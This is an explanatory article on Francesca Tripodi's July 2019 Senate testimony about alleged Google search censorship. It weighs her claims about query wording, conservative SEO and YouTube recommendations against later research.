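# Francesca Tripodi's 2019 Senate testimony on Google and claims of search censorship

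## What was the Senate hearing about, and why did Tripodi testify?

On 16 July 2019 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on whether Google suppresses conservative views in its search results. Its chair was Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had long accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. Francesca Tripodi, then an assistant professor of sociology at James Madison University in Virginia, argued that Google was not censoring conservatives. She said search results depend mainly on the words people type and on the material that politicians and media producers write to match those words. Another witness, the psychologist Robert Epstein, testified that biased results had shifted millions of votes.

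The hearing took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on the Constitution. The official record of the session, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019), lists two panels. Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, sat alone on the first. Five people followed on the second:

- Dennis Prager, co-founder of the conservative video producer PragerU, who complained that YouTube, a Google company, restricted some of its videos
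- Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers
- Andy Parker, the father of Alison Parker, a journalist whom a gunman killed during a live broadcast in 2015
- Tripodi
- Epstein, of the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California, whose written statement bears the date 16 June by mistake

### From query to ranking

The dispute was over ranking, the order in which a search engine lists its results. Before anyone searches, Google's software collects web pages into an index, which held hundreds of billions of pages, according to *Testimony of Karan Bhatia* (Bhatia, 2019). When a person enters search terms, a series of algorithms (sets of instructions for a computer) finds matching pages, weighs them on many factors and puts them in order.

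Google described some of those factors in its written replies to senators, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*. They include the words of the query, the relevance and usability of each page, the expertise of the source and the user's own settings. Their weights depend on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search about the news than in a search for a definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Is or Isn't Google Politically Neutral?* (2019) reported more than 200 factors, including how many links lead to a site and how fast its pages load. In the July statement, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, Tripodi said that Google also records what people search for, how long they stay on a page and which links they click, and uses the habits of people with similar queries to decide which sources count as authoritative. Tripodi added that the full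 workings are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can describe them with certainty.

Google's staff change the search algorithms rather than order results by hand, which would be impractical because 15 per cent of each day's queries are new to the company. Bhatia told the senators that outside "quality raters" judge proposed changes against published guidelines, which cover a page's expertise, authority and trustworthiness but not its politics. In 2018 Google ran more than 650,000 experiments, with raters and with live users, and made more than 3,200 changes to Search.

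Publishers respond with search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and labelling content so that search engines place it higher. For example, a bakery might title its page "birthday cakes in Houston" because customers type those words. Publishers can also add tags, which are keywords attached to a page or video so that machines can classify it. Tags are a kind of metadata, or information about a piece of content, and viewers may never see them. Google did not name tags among the ranking factors in its replies, but it listed only a sample of those factors, so the replies don't show how much tags count.

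### The empty chair in April

The July hearing followed up on one held on 10 April 2019, when the same subcommittee discussed alleged censorship by technology companies in general. Carlos Monje Jr. of Twitter and Neil Potts of Facebook were on the first panel, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stifling Free Speech* (2019). Google sent nobody. NPR's *GOP Puts Google Search On Trial In DC* (2019) reported that Google "failed to attend", but that account is incomplete.

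Google had offered a witness, Max Pappas, who handled the company's outreach to conservatives and had once worked for Cruz, according to Axios' *Senate committee rejects Google witness for hearing on censorship*. The committee's Republican majority turned him down as too junior. Twitter and Facebook were sending people with "director" in their titles, and Pappas had become an "acting director" only that month. A committee staffer told Axios that Google could not supply someone more senior in time and that the subcommittee would hold a separate hearing with Google alone. Google said it had offered its most qualified expert and was happy to testify. The senators left an empty chair for the company, according to The Algemeiner's *Facebook, Google Accused of Anti-Conservative Bias at US Senate Hearing* (2019), and Cruz said he would return to what he called "Google's censorship of free speech".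 The dispute in April was over Pappas's rank, so the episode is poor evidence that Google was unwilling to answer questions.

### Cruz's charge and the threat to Section 230

Cruz had settled on his view before Bhatia spoke. In a television interview ahead of the hearing, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz: Google Is a Monopoly That Is Abusing Its Power*, he accused Google of using monopoly power "to silence voices they don't like". He proposed removing the company's legal immunity for what users post, enforcing the antitrust laws, and investigating technology companies for fraud or breach of contract. A day earlier, he and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had asked the Federal Trade Commission to study how the large companies curate content, a request Hawley's office announced in *Senators Hawley and Cruz Ask FTC to Investigate Tech Censorship Practices* (2019).

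At the hearing, Cruz cited as evidence that Google handled almost 90 per cent of American searches, and that in 2016, 88 of its executives had given money to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and none to Donald Trump's (The Washington Times, 2019). He also produced an internal Google document from March 2018, titled "The Good Censor", which described a move by technology firms away from unmediated free speech "and toward censorship and moderation". Bhatia called the document a thought experiment by the marketing team.

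These facts show that Google had great power over what Americans read, that its executives leaned Democratic, and that people inside the company were thinking about moderation. They don't directly show whether Google slanted the order of its search results. A company full of Clinton donors could still run a neutral search engine, so answering that question requires examining the results.

The immunity that Cruz threatened comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under this law, a website that hosts other people's posts does not count as their publisher, so someone defamed in a post can sue its author but generally not the site. The law also protects sites when they take down material they consider objectionable. Cruz said Congress gave this immunity in exchange for political neutrality. He argued that unless the companies could supply "clear, compelling data and evidence"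 of neutrality, they should lose what he called a subsidy. But as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the statute does not require neutrality, and platforms may moderate as they see fit and keep their protection. Congress could add a neutrality requirement, but there was none for Google to violate in 2019.

Andy Parker wanted Section 230 gone because he thought its immunity let Google take down too little, whereas Cruz blamed the same immunity for Google taking down too much. The killer had filmed the murder and posted the video, and conspiracy theorists had since reused the footage in videos calling the killing a hoax. Parker testified that Google told him to flag the videos himself, and that the law gave the company no incentive to remove them, according to Next TV's *Sen. Cruz: Big Tech Needs to Prove No Bias or Lose Sec. 230*.

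Section 230 is still in force. Cruz, who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed full repeal at a hearing in March 2026, arguing that platforms facing lawsuits would censor more, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026). He remained open to narrower changes. In September 2026 his committee voted 18–10 to approve his bill letting people sue when officials coerce platforms or broadcasters into removing speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The bill targets government conduct, whereas in 2019 Cruz was threatening the companies over their own conduct.

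### Google's answer

"Google is not politically biased," Bhatia told the subcommittee. He argued mainly that Google had a commercial reason to stay neutral, because a search engine that half the country distrusted would lose users. He also said Google's analysts had found no difference by party in how often people clicked through to the official websites of members of Congress. Of the ten Senate YouTube channels with the most views, he said, six belonged to Republicans and four to Democrats; ranked by views per video, six belonged to Democrats and four to Republicans.

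The figures are weak support for the claim. Someone who looks up a senator's official site usually wants that site, so the clicks are little evidence of what Google shows a person who asks about a disputed news story. Views on YouTube partly reflect how popular a senator is. Bhatia also cited a more direct test by *The Economist*. The magazine built a statistical model of how often each news site ought to appear, given its output, reach and accuracy. It then searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018 and compared the resulting 175,000 links with the model's predictions. It found no sign of political favouritism. However, the test covered only the News tab, and it treated accuracy as a fair reason to rank one outlet above another, a premise that a critic who thinks the usual judgements of accuracy are slanted would not accept.

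Hawley pressed Bhatia to let an independent third party audit Google's content moderation, and Bhatia repeatedly declined. The Washington Times reported that Facebook and Twitter had both agreed to outside audits, but Bhatia described Google's situation as "very different" and doubted that a single audit of all its guidelines and policies "would be viable". That objection has some merit, given how many products Google runs. But without an audit, senators had to take the company's account of its own systems largely on trust, and researchers had to keep inferring how Search works from its results.

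Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Bhatia whether Google had ever blacklisted a company, group, individual or outlet for political reasons. He replied that "we don't use blacklists, whitelists to influence our search results". When she followed up, he gave a narrower answer, that Google did not use such lists "to favor political outcomes". In November 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google did keep blacklists, which removed certain sites or stopped them from appearing in some kinds of results, and that two employees had to approve each change. The advocacy group Campaign for Accountability then asked the subcommittee to refer Bhatia to the Justice Department for possible false statements. Its letter, *Referral of Karan Bhatia for Potential False Statements Violations* (2019), quotes the exchange from C-SPAN's video of the hearing, along with the newspaper's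 findings. If the *Journal* was right, Bhatia's first answer was false, but nothing the letter quotes from the *Journal* contradicts his narrower one.

### Hirono's objection

Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought the hearing addressed the wrong problem. She called the charge of anti-conservative bias baseless and compared the session to "Groundhog Day" because the subcommittee had covered the same subject in April. Besides *The Economist*'s test, she cited a 37-week study by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in which right-leaning Facebook pages drew more interaction than left-leaning ones, and an analysis by Twitter that found no significant difference in how often people saw tweets from the two parties in Congress. Neither the Media Matters study nor the Twitter analysis concerns Google, and right-leaning pages could have drawn more interaction even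 if Facebook had suppressed them to some extent.

More broadly, Hirono argued that "fears of being tarred as biased" had made companies hesitate to act against racist and harassing content. Broadband Breakfast connected this to a report in *Vice* that Twitter had held back from using its automated methods against white supremacist posts for fear of also catching Republican politicians. That would be a direct example of what Hirono described, though at Twitter rather than Google. For Google, she pointed to Andy Parker's long effort to get the footage of his daughter's death off YouTube. His experience is strong evidence that moderation was failing, but it is less clear that fear of looking biased was the cause. Parker himself blamed Section 230.

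### Tripodi's part

Tripodi brought to this argument research on the people doing the searching, which the senators and Google mostly lacked. Tripodi had studied technology and society for a decade, most recently through an in-depth study of how Republican voters decide what is true in the news. Tripodi had presented some of this work on the second panel of the subcommittee's 10 April hearing, and opened the July statement by referring to it.

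In her July testimony, Tripodi argued that studies that find Google biased against conservatives are flawed because they ignore the queries people choose for themselves. She also said that conservative media organisations understand SEO and can game the system, and that YouTube is a privately held company, not the new "public square" that some believe it to be.

The three claims in Tripodi's April statement, also published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, had a different emphasis. The first was that the words people type are the main influence on search results. In July, Tripodi used that idea to attack rival research, naming Epstein as the rival. The second claim barely changed. In April, Tripodi said many conservative producers "excel" at optimisation for search engines and social media, and in July that they "game the system". The third claim changed completely. In April, Tripodi warned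 that conspiracy theories spread in data voids, where legitimate content is missing. A data void is a search term with so little content that whoever publishes on it first controls the results. In July, Tripodi left out data voids and instead discussed whether a private company's decisions about videos can violate anyone's freedom of speech, using PragerU, whose co-founder was on the same panel, as the main example.

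## Do the words people type decide what Google shows them?

Tripodi argued that the words people type largely decide what Google shows them. In her view, people's political views shape the words they search for, and they take the results as independent confirmation because they regard Google as neutral. In her July statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she said that search phrases "are encoded with biases before they hit the browser". On this account, a conservative and a liberal could check the same news story on Google and each come away more convinced of their own views, even if nobody at the company had favoured either side.

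Showing that different wording leads to different results takes separate evidence from showing that those results change people's minds. Two people could word a search differently and still get the same pages, or they could get different pages and change their minds.

### Fieldwork among Virginia Republicans

The argument came from fieldwork that Tripodi described in *Searching for Alternative Facts* (2018), a report for the research institute Data & Society. From May 2017 to January 2018, which included Virginia's election for governor, she spent hundreds of hours with two Republican groups, a women's club and a college group. She attended meetings, rallies, Bible studies and church services, and held interviews and focus groups with fourteen men and sixteen women aged 18 to 70.

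Tripodi met people who read widely and checked what they read, though many commentators had blamed Trump's 2016 victory on voters who believed fake news. One congressional staffer followed *The Wall Street Journal*, NPR, the BBC and Al Jazeera, among others, and tried to hear or read a speech in full before looking at any story about it. Tripodi named this habit scriptural inference, which means checking news against original texts by close reading, as in Bible study. At one Bible study she attended, thirty people spent an hour on about twenty lines of scripture. A pastor took a group through lines of a new tax bill in the same way and urged them to read the bill themselves at home rather than trust the coverage.

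People who read like this put great weight on exact wording. A lawyer whom Tripodi calls Hannah distrusted reports of Trump's remarks about the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville because, she said, the words that reporters attributed to him "never came from his mouth". They search the same way, checking a statement by typing its exact words from the speech or document into Google.

Everyone Tripodi asked about doing their "own research" said it began with a Google search, and few understood how Google orders its results. One woman read the first three to five articles, assuming they were the most clicked. A student said Google "works as a fact checker". Another, Sarah, noticed that her searches rarely turned up other points of view, and took this to mean there were none. This is good evidence that these thirty people trusted Google's results, though it can't show how common such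 trust is.

The evidence about how people worded their searches is weaker, because Tripodi relied on what they told her and did not record the searches. Many voters she questioned as they left the polls in June 2017 said they had "Googled" the candidates, and one said she had simply typed in their names, which is a neutral query.

### Football ratings and a fake company

Tripodi ran her own searches to find out how much wording matters. The first pair concerned the National Football League (NFL), some of whose players were kneeling in protest during the national anthem. On 24 September 2017, Trump tweeted that the protests were hurting the league's television ratings. When Tripodi searched for "NFL ratings down", all the top headlines said viewership had fallen, and Fox News linked the fall to the protests. When she searched for "NFL ratings up", the headlines said fans were still supporting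 the league.

But "up" and "down" are opposite claims, and software that matches search terms to headlines will find headlines containing those words whatever the searcher's politics. Tripodi assumed that someone who trusted Trump would type the first phrase and someone who doubted him would type the second. She did not report searching for just "NFL ratings", which either of them might have typed.

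In her July statement, Tripodi describes the tweet and then says what a search would have returned "at the time", but the screenshots in her 2018 report are dated 25 January 2018, four months after the tweet. News results change quickly, so although the searches show that changing one word changed the headlines, they can't show what someone checking Trump's claim in September would have seen.

The second pair of searches shows the effect of wording more clearly. At a phone bank for the governor's race, callers had a script accusing Ralph Northam, the Democratic candidate, of approving $1.4 million in public money for "a fake Chinese company". Tripodi asked the organiser for information to send to doubters, and he told her they could "Google it!" She first searched for "Northam fake Chinese company". Google returned a local newspaper article, coverage of who was behind an advertisement making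 the accusation, and a FactCheck.org page on what the advertisement left out. When she added "1.4 million", the results became largely Republican-leaning. That figure came from a campaign by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and Northam's opponent also used it.

The figure is a detail that a careful person would copy from the script, and adding it does not reverse the claim the way swapping "down" for "up" does. The search shows how someone could try to check an accusation and end up reading mostly the people who made it.

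Still, these are two pairs of searches by one researcher. Tripodi acknowledged that she had not accounted for her own search history, which can affect what Google returns, and that her interviewees might have seen different results. She had not studied liberals, though she expected the same pattern among them. She wrote that her evidence "only scratches the surface" of Google's role in keeping people inside their existing beliefs.

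She was less cautious in front of the senators. She said in her statement that her research "demonstrates time and again" that conservatism thrives online and that, for some searches, it might be the only perspective Google returns. She also cited a YouTube search for "PragerU censorship", whose top results were conservative videos confirming that the threat was real. Like the earlier searches, this was a single test of a phrase that already contained the accusation.

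### How far politics shapes the query

Later research supports the first step of the argument, but the effect is mostly small. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people about their beliefs on six subjects, such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and what search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated whether each term leaned in one direction, as "caffeine health risks" does. Depending on the subject, 9 to 34 per cent of the terms did. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their search terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, which still leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation in the search terms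 unexplained.

Their one openly political example gave a higher correlation, 0.53. Between the 2020 presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in states that had voted more heavily Republican were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the Biden equivalents. But this compares whole states, and correlations between state averages are usually stronger than correlations between individuals because averaging hides the differences among people within each state.

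Records of actual searches also suggest a moderate effect. Menchen-Trevino and colleagues followed the online behaviour of 45 politically diverse Americans for six months. The participants' queries favoured their own side, but "not overwhelmingly so", and they often searched for the other party too. In a review of this research, *Google, How Should I Vote?* (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) reported that openly partisan wording was very rare in these queries and did not always match the searcher's own politics.

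The review also covers evidence on the other side. In one experiment, 54 people chose from a list of queries on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and tended to pick those that matched their views. Because choosing a slanted query from a list is easier than thinking of one, the experiment may overstate how often people type such queries themselves. Vziatysheva and colleagues then surveyed 1,100 Swiss citizens before two votes on pensions, asking what they would search for. They found no direct evidence that people worded their queries to favour their own side, and suggested that pensions were less polarising than the subjects of earlier studies.

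Political views can also affect a query without making it openly partisan. *Searching differently?* (2024), a study of Dutch internet users, found that people with more positive attitudes to immigration were more likely to search for it in humanitarian terms, which a count of partisan words would miss. So Tripodi was probably right that outlook influences wording, but most political searches are much milder than "NFL ratings down".

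### The mainstreaming effect

The broad version of Tripodi's claim is harder to support at the second step, from words to results. For *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) asked people in California, Ohio and Texas just before the elections what they would type to learn about a Senate candidate. They sorted the answers by whether the person was liberal or conservative, and ran 1,878 different queries on Google the day before the vote, using a browser with no search history.

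They measured the overlap between the two sides by dividing the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 different queries and liberals 170. The two sides shared 29 queries, an overlap of 0.17 (29/170). Those queries returned 1,056 and 838 different links, respectively, and 365 links were shared, an overlap of 0.44. The averages for all six candidates were almost identical to these, so the results overlapped about two and a half times as much as the queries.

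The websites behind the links matched even more closely. The correlation between how often each site appeared for liberals and for conservatives was 0.985, and 0.970 when the researchers used only queries that only one side had suggested. Sites that appeared for only one side made up 4 per cent of the results for liberals' queries and 6 per cent for conservatives'. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a mainstreaming effect, meaning that differently worded partisan queries return many of the same mainstream sources.

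The finding has limits that slightly favour Tripodi's argument. The study relied on what people said they would search for, and it ignored the order of the results, although her interviewees cared most about the top few. Ten large sites also accounted for 54 per cent of the results on average, which by itself raises the correlation. Most importantly, one website can publish stories that support opposite views. Less than half of the individual links overlapped, so two people could see the same newspapers but read different articles. The two NFL searches could have returned the same outlets with opposite headlines.

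But mainstreaming is likely to be the normal case, because few of the queries presupposed an answer. Just over half were only the candidate's name or a description of the race, such as "california senate 2018". Where liberals and conservatives differed, they often differed in the subjects they searched for. In California, for example, conservatives asked more about the Democrat's background, and liberals asked more about her positions.

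A larger study found that the results of name searches were similarly concentrated. For *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran daily searches from locations across the country for the names of members of the House of Representatives during the last four months of 2020. Seven websites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64 per cent of all the results.

Poudel and Weninger (2025), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, seem at first to support Tripodi. They searched for 57 disputed issues on the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, first with neutral wording and then with "Biden" or "Trump" added. They write in their summary that ideologically driven queries make the biases in search results worse. Headlines varied more when a query included a politician's name, though Google's varied less than the other two engines' did.

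Poudel and Weninger's results on the sources are harder to interpret. They write in one passage that the "Trump" queries drew more ideologically extreme outlets than the others, but elsewhere that the same queries shifted the results towards left-leaning outlets. They scored outlets from −3 for the extreme left to +3 for the extreme right, so both could be true if the average outlet was already slightly left of centre, since a shift further left would also be a shift away from the middle. They don't say this, but their discussion treats the leftward shift as the main finding.

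On that reading, adding "Trump" had the opposite effect from the one Tripodi's argument would predict for a conservative query. Poudel and Weninger suggest that search engines may be balancing the query, or that left-leaning outlets write more about Trump. The second explanation doesn't require search engines to treat the query differently. Both Trump's critics and his supporters type his name, so the study provides little evidence about how either group searches.

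### When the query assumes the answer

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether searching with slanted terms changes people's opinions. They assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their opinions afterwards. On all six subjects, opinions differed in the direction of the assigned search. The gap was 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates, a small effect by the usual standards, and 1.39 for nuclear energy, a very large one. In a follow-up on caffeine, people saw identical results whichever search they were assigned, and their opinions did not differ, so it was the results that had changed people's minds and not the wording alone.

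This is better evidence than Tripodi's paired searches because people were randomly assigned the searches they ran. It also supports her view that people search in good faith. In the studies that asked about motives, only 5 to 11 per cent said they had written their query to confirm what they already believed.

The effect was much smaller when people wrote their own queries. In another experiment, 751 people chose a search term about caffeine, and then half used it while the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones in both groups, but the balanced search modestly weakened the link, with a coefficient of 0.55 compared with 0.64 for people using their own terms. Leung and Urminsky also warn that the effect may be weaker on polarised subjects, where people resist changing their minds. One of Tripodi's interviewees fits that description, since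 she would respond to a search that contradicted her by searching again to see whether someone was deceiving her.

Chatbots can produce the same effect. Leung and Urminsky showed people answers that ChatGPT 3.5 had given to slanted queries. Beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy again moved in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. In a later test, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Some got an answer written to be as relevant as possible, and others got one written to be balanced. Those who got the balanced answer came away with a more positive view of ageing and found the answer just as useful.

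An early AI version of Bing sometimes broadened queries by itself, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". The tests show that a chatbot can follow the slant of a question, but not how often current ones do, because the systems tested are several generations old.

### Rare phrases and ordinary searches

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest test of searching for exact phrases. In one experiment, people used Google to judge recent news articles while a browser extension recorded their searches and the top ten results. About 9 per cent of the queries about false or misleading articles copied the article's headline or web address. Of those, 77 per cent returned at least one source that the company NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 21 per cent of other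 queries. When the researchers removed the false article itself from the results, the figures fell to 57 and 18 per cent.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among people checking it, 63 per cent of the searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable source. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so most of the results for it came from people promoting the idea. The "$1.4 million" in the Northam search probably had a similar effect.

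In the same experiment, people who had to search were about 11 percentage points more likely to believe a false article than people who did not. The increase was concentrated among those whose results included unreliable sites. But the experiment did not assign the quality of the results at random, so it can't prove that those sites caused the increase.

These findings support Tripodi's point about exact phrases but complicate her explanation of who uses them. Aslett and colleagues found that people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in a headline or web address, after accounting for whether the article suited their politics. Tripodi's interviewees may well have learned in Bible study to focus on exact words, but people can copy a headline for much simpler reasons.

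Such phrases are also a small part of what people search for. Robertson, Williams and colleagues estimated in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) that only 0.44 to 1.16 per cent of 1.4 million queries shared on social media led to data voids filled with low-quality results. A rare phrase can still matter a great deal to the people who use it, especially if a campaign has supplied it. Tripodi told the senators that what people get from Google depends "primarily" on what they search and what content is available. As a claim about politics in general, this gives too much weight to wording. When people search for rare, loaded phrases, a word or two can decide whether they see reliable sources at all. But in ordinary searches about candidates, liberals and conservatives see mostly the same websites, and their wording has more effect on which articles they find there.

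## How did Tripodi say media producers steer searches, and is that an answer to the censorship charge?

Tripodi's second argument was that conservative media companies are especially good at search engine optimisation. If she was right, that skill explains much of their success online. But it would not by itself disprove the censorship charge, because Google could still be suppressing their content in search results.

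### What the tags show

Tripodi's main example in July was "AOC", the nickname of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York. Tripodi and a data scientist had obtained the tags that news channels attach to their YouTube videos. According to her statement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Fox News was 6.7 times as likely as its liberal rival MSNBC to use "AOC" as a tag. She reported that when she searched Google for "AOC" on 9 July, the top stories came from Fox News and the *New York Post*, both conservative outlets. She wrote that this matching was "not accidental".

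The ratio is hard to interpret because she did not give the underlying figures. Fox might have tagged 67 per cent of its videos "AOC" and MSNBC 10 per cent, or the shares might have been 0.67 and 0.1 per cent. Fox may also have talked about Ocasio-Cortez more often, in which case the tag simply described the videos. The tags were also from YouTube, while the search results were news stories on Google.

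Tripodi had used PragerU as the example in her April statement, also published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. She said it tagged as many of its videos "democrat" as "republican", and more of them with phrases like "feminism" or "womens march" than with words like "conservative". She argued that this brought the videos to people looking for liberal content. But "feminism" is an accurate tag for a video attacking feminism, and a video comparing the two parties would reasonably have both parties' names as tags.

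Google and YouTube both play down the importance of tags. Google (2009) announced that its web search ignored the "keywords meta tag", a list of search terms hidden in a page's code, because so many sites had stuffed it with irrelevant words. Google's *SEO Starter Guide* still states that Search doesn't use it. YouTube's tags are a separate feature. On its help page for video makers, YouTube says they play a "minimal role" in how viewers find a video, mainly helping when people misspell the subject, and that titles, thumbnails and descriptions matter more. The page is undated, so it may not describe how the site worked at the time of the July 2019 hearing.

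Tafesse (2020), however, found in *YouTube marketing* that videos with more tags had more views, up to 17 tags, beyond which views fell. This is a correlation, and marketers who choose their tags carefully probably also write better titles, which could raise views too.

So the tags are better evidence of what producers were trying to do than of what made their videos rank highly. Tripodi's broader point could hold even if tags had little effect on ranking. YouTube tells creators that its search ranks videos by how well the title, description and content match the query, and by how much engagement they attract for that search. A producer who puts "AOC" in a title may therefore gain an advantage over one who writes "Representative Ocasio-Cortez", whatever tags either uses.

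Tripodi's most useful evidence against the censorship charge was her YouTube search for "social justice", where the first result was a PragerU video criticising the idea, with more than 1.1 million views. A company trying to hide conservative opinion would be unlikely to put it at the top of a search for a liberal phrase. But one search doesn't show how YouTube treated conservative videos in general.

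### Data voids and planted phrases

Producers have the most control when nobody else is using a phrase. Tripodi's clearest example of a data void in the April testimony was "crisis actor", a term conspiracy theorists use for people they accuse of pretending to be victims of mass shootings. The conspiracy theorists published so much material containing the phrase that anyone who later searched for it would find their version of events.

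She said conservative producers use a similar method with phrases that circulate almost entirely in right-wing media. They first publish content around a phrase online, and then talk radio or Fox News brings the phrase to a larger audience. People who hear it and search for it then find content from the same producers.

The example was Nellie Ohr, who had worked for Fusion GPS, the research firm that hired the former British spy Christopher Steele to investigate Trump's links to Russia. Her husband, Bruce Ohr, had been a senior Justice Department official. When Tripodi searched for her name, the first seven results came from conservative outlets, including Fox News, The Daily Caller and the *Washington Examiner*.

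The example shows who dominated the results, but not how. Tripodi gave no dates for the articles or broadcasts, so the senators could not check whether the phrase started online and moved to television, or whether anyone coordinated it. Ohr's job and marriage were also real, so a conservative could look at the same seven results and conclude that other outlets had ignored a legitimate story. Either way, Google was showing people conservative sources, which is evidence against suppression for that query.

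Tripodi developed the argument in *The Propagandists' Playbook* (2022), a book about how conservative politicians and pundits use search to spread their message. She discussed its ideas in a podcast interview with Truss, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. The book borrows the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's concept of a "deep story", a narrative that people have heard so often that it feels true and that a word or two can bring to mind. For Trump's supporters, the name "Nellie Ohr" could evoke the story that Democrats were out to get him.

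This explains why an audience would search for an obscure name, which the 2019 testimony left unexplained. It also makes the theory less dependent on false information, since Tripodi told Truss that such campaigns often contain "kernels of truth". But a deep story is an interpretation of what people are thinking when they search, and search results can't confirm it.

### From conservative videos to extremist ones

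In her July testimony, Tripodi also made the more serious charge that popular conservative channels lead YouTube viewers to extremists. She explained that when people watch one video and then another, YouTube links the two and becomes more likely to suggest the second to new viewers of the first. Conservative channels regularly host far-right guests, she said, so YouTube suggests those guests' own content. In her view, this was how PragerU, which tries to distance itself from extremism, became a "related channel" to outspoken white supremacists. She also cited the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had watched videos of Trump rallies and found that YouTube's autoplay moved on to white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial.

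Early research mostly supported the idea that recommendations can lead to extremist material. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey, covered seven studies of the question, and six implicated YouTube's recommendations. Later studies suggest that such recommendations exist but are a small share of all recommendations.

The largest test is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023). They created 100,000 automated accounts and had each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, from very left to very right. The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for up to 20 videos. The researchers counted how often the suggestions came from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic.

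Those channels supplied 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth. Because the chains were long, 36 per cent of all accounts and 40 per cent of the very-right accounts encountered at least one such channel. The slant of the videos hardly changed. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for very-right accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79. This is a much smaller shift than Tripodi suggested when she said that YouTube "provides its audiences with more extreme versions" of what they have watched.

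The same audit included a test closer to her argument about mainstream conservative channels. Haroon and colleagues trained more than thirty accounts only on Fox News, and a growing share of their recommendations came from problematic channels. But the same happened to accounts trained only on MSNBC. The researchers did not examine which guests had appeared on which channels, so the audit can't show whether guests create the links. Their list of problematic channels also included categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", which cover more than extremism.

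The evidence better supports Tripodi's claim that YouTube follows a conservative video with more conservative videos. In the audit, about 82 per cent of the first homepage recommendations for very-right accounts were right or very right, and 77 per cent of those for very-left accounts were left or very left. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of France's 2022 presidential campaign, also found that what people had already watched influenced which political videos YouTube suggested.

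Researchers disagree about whether YouTube's recommendation system favours one side overall. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, partly because accounts trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos got mostly right-leaning suggestions. In the same year, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion using their own simulated users in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. Neither Cruz nor his critics can therefore treat the direction of any bias as settled.

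People also don't follow every suggestion, as automated accounts do, and being shown a video may not change their views. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in 2025, reports four experiments in which almost 9,000 people used a site that resembled YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term. The experiments could not rule out slower effects, or effects on a small group of vulnerable viewers.

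Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, looked at that smaller group. They surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, and identified those who had become much more willing to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. Of these, 52 had watched enough YouTube to analyse. The videos they watched had 13 per cent more grievance language and about 7 per cent more angry language than those watched by 286 people whose views had stayed stable. But the anger in what they watched fell by 31 per cent over the year, which doesn't fit steady escalation. The study also found that what channels produced influenced what people watched more than what people watched influenced what channels produced. That supports Tripodi's emphasis on producers, though the sample is small.

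The recommendation claim also creates a problem for the rest of her testimony, in which she told the senators that users largely determine what they get. If YouTube can lead viewers to extremists they never searched for, then its design also influences what they see, independently of the words they type.

### Prager's restricted videos

Tripodi's third argument was that Google, Facebook and Twitter are private companies, "sophisticated advertising firms" with no obligation to give anyone a platform. She added that conservatives were doing well on them, and that "if content is readily available, it is not being suppressed." Her example was PragerU, which had more than 2.2 million YouTube subscribers. A video it uploaded the day before she wrote her statement had drawn over 15,000 views within hours, and a Google search for its name returned its website, Twitter account and YouTube channel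 at the top.

Dennis Prager made the opposite case in *Statement by Dennis Prager to Senate Committee* (2019). He told the senators that YouTube had restricted 56 of PragerU's 320 five-minute videos, including one about the Ten Commandments. He said Google had never explained why, and that the real reason was the videos' conservative perspective.

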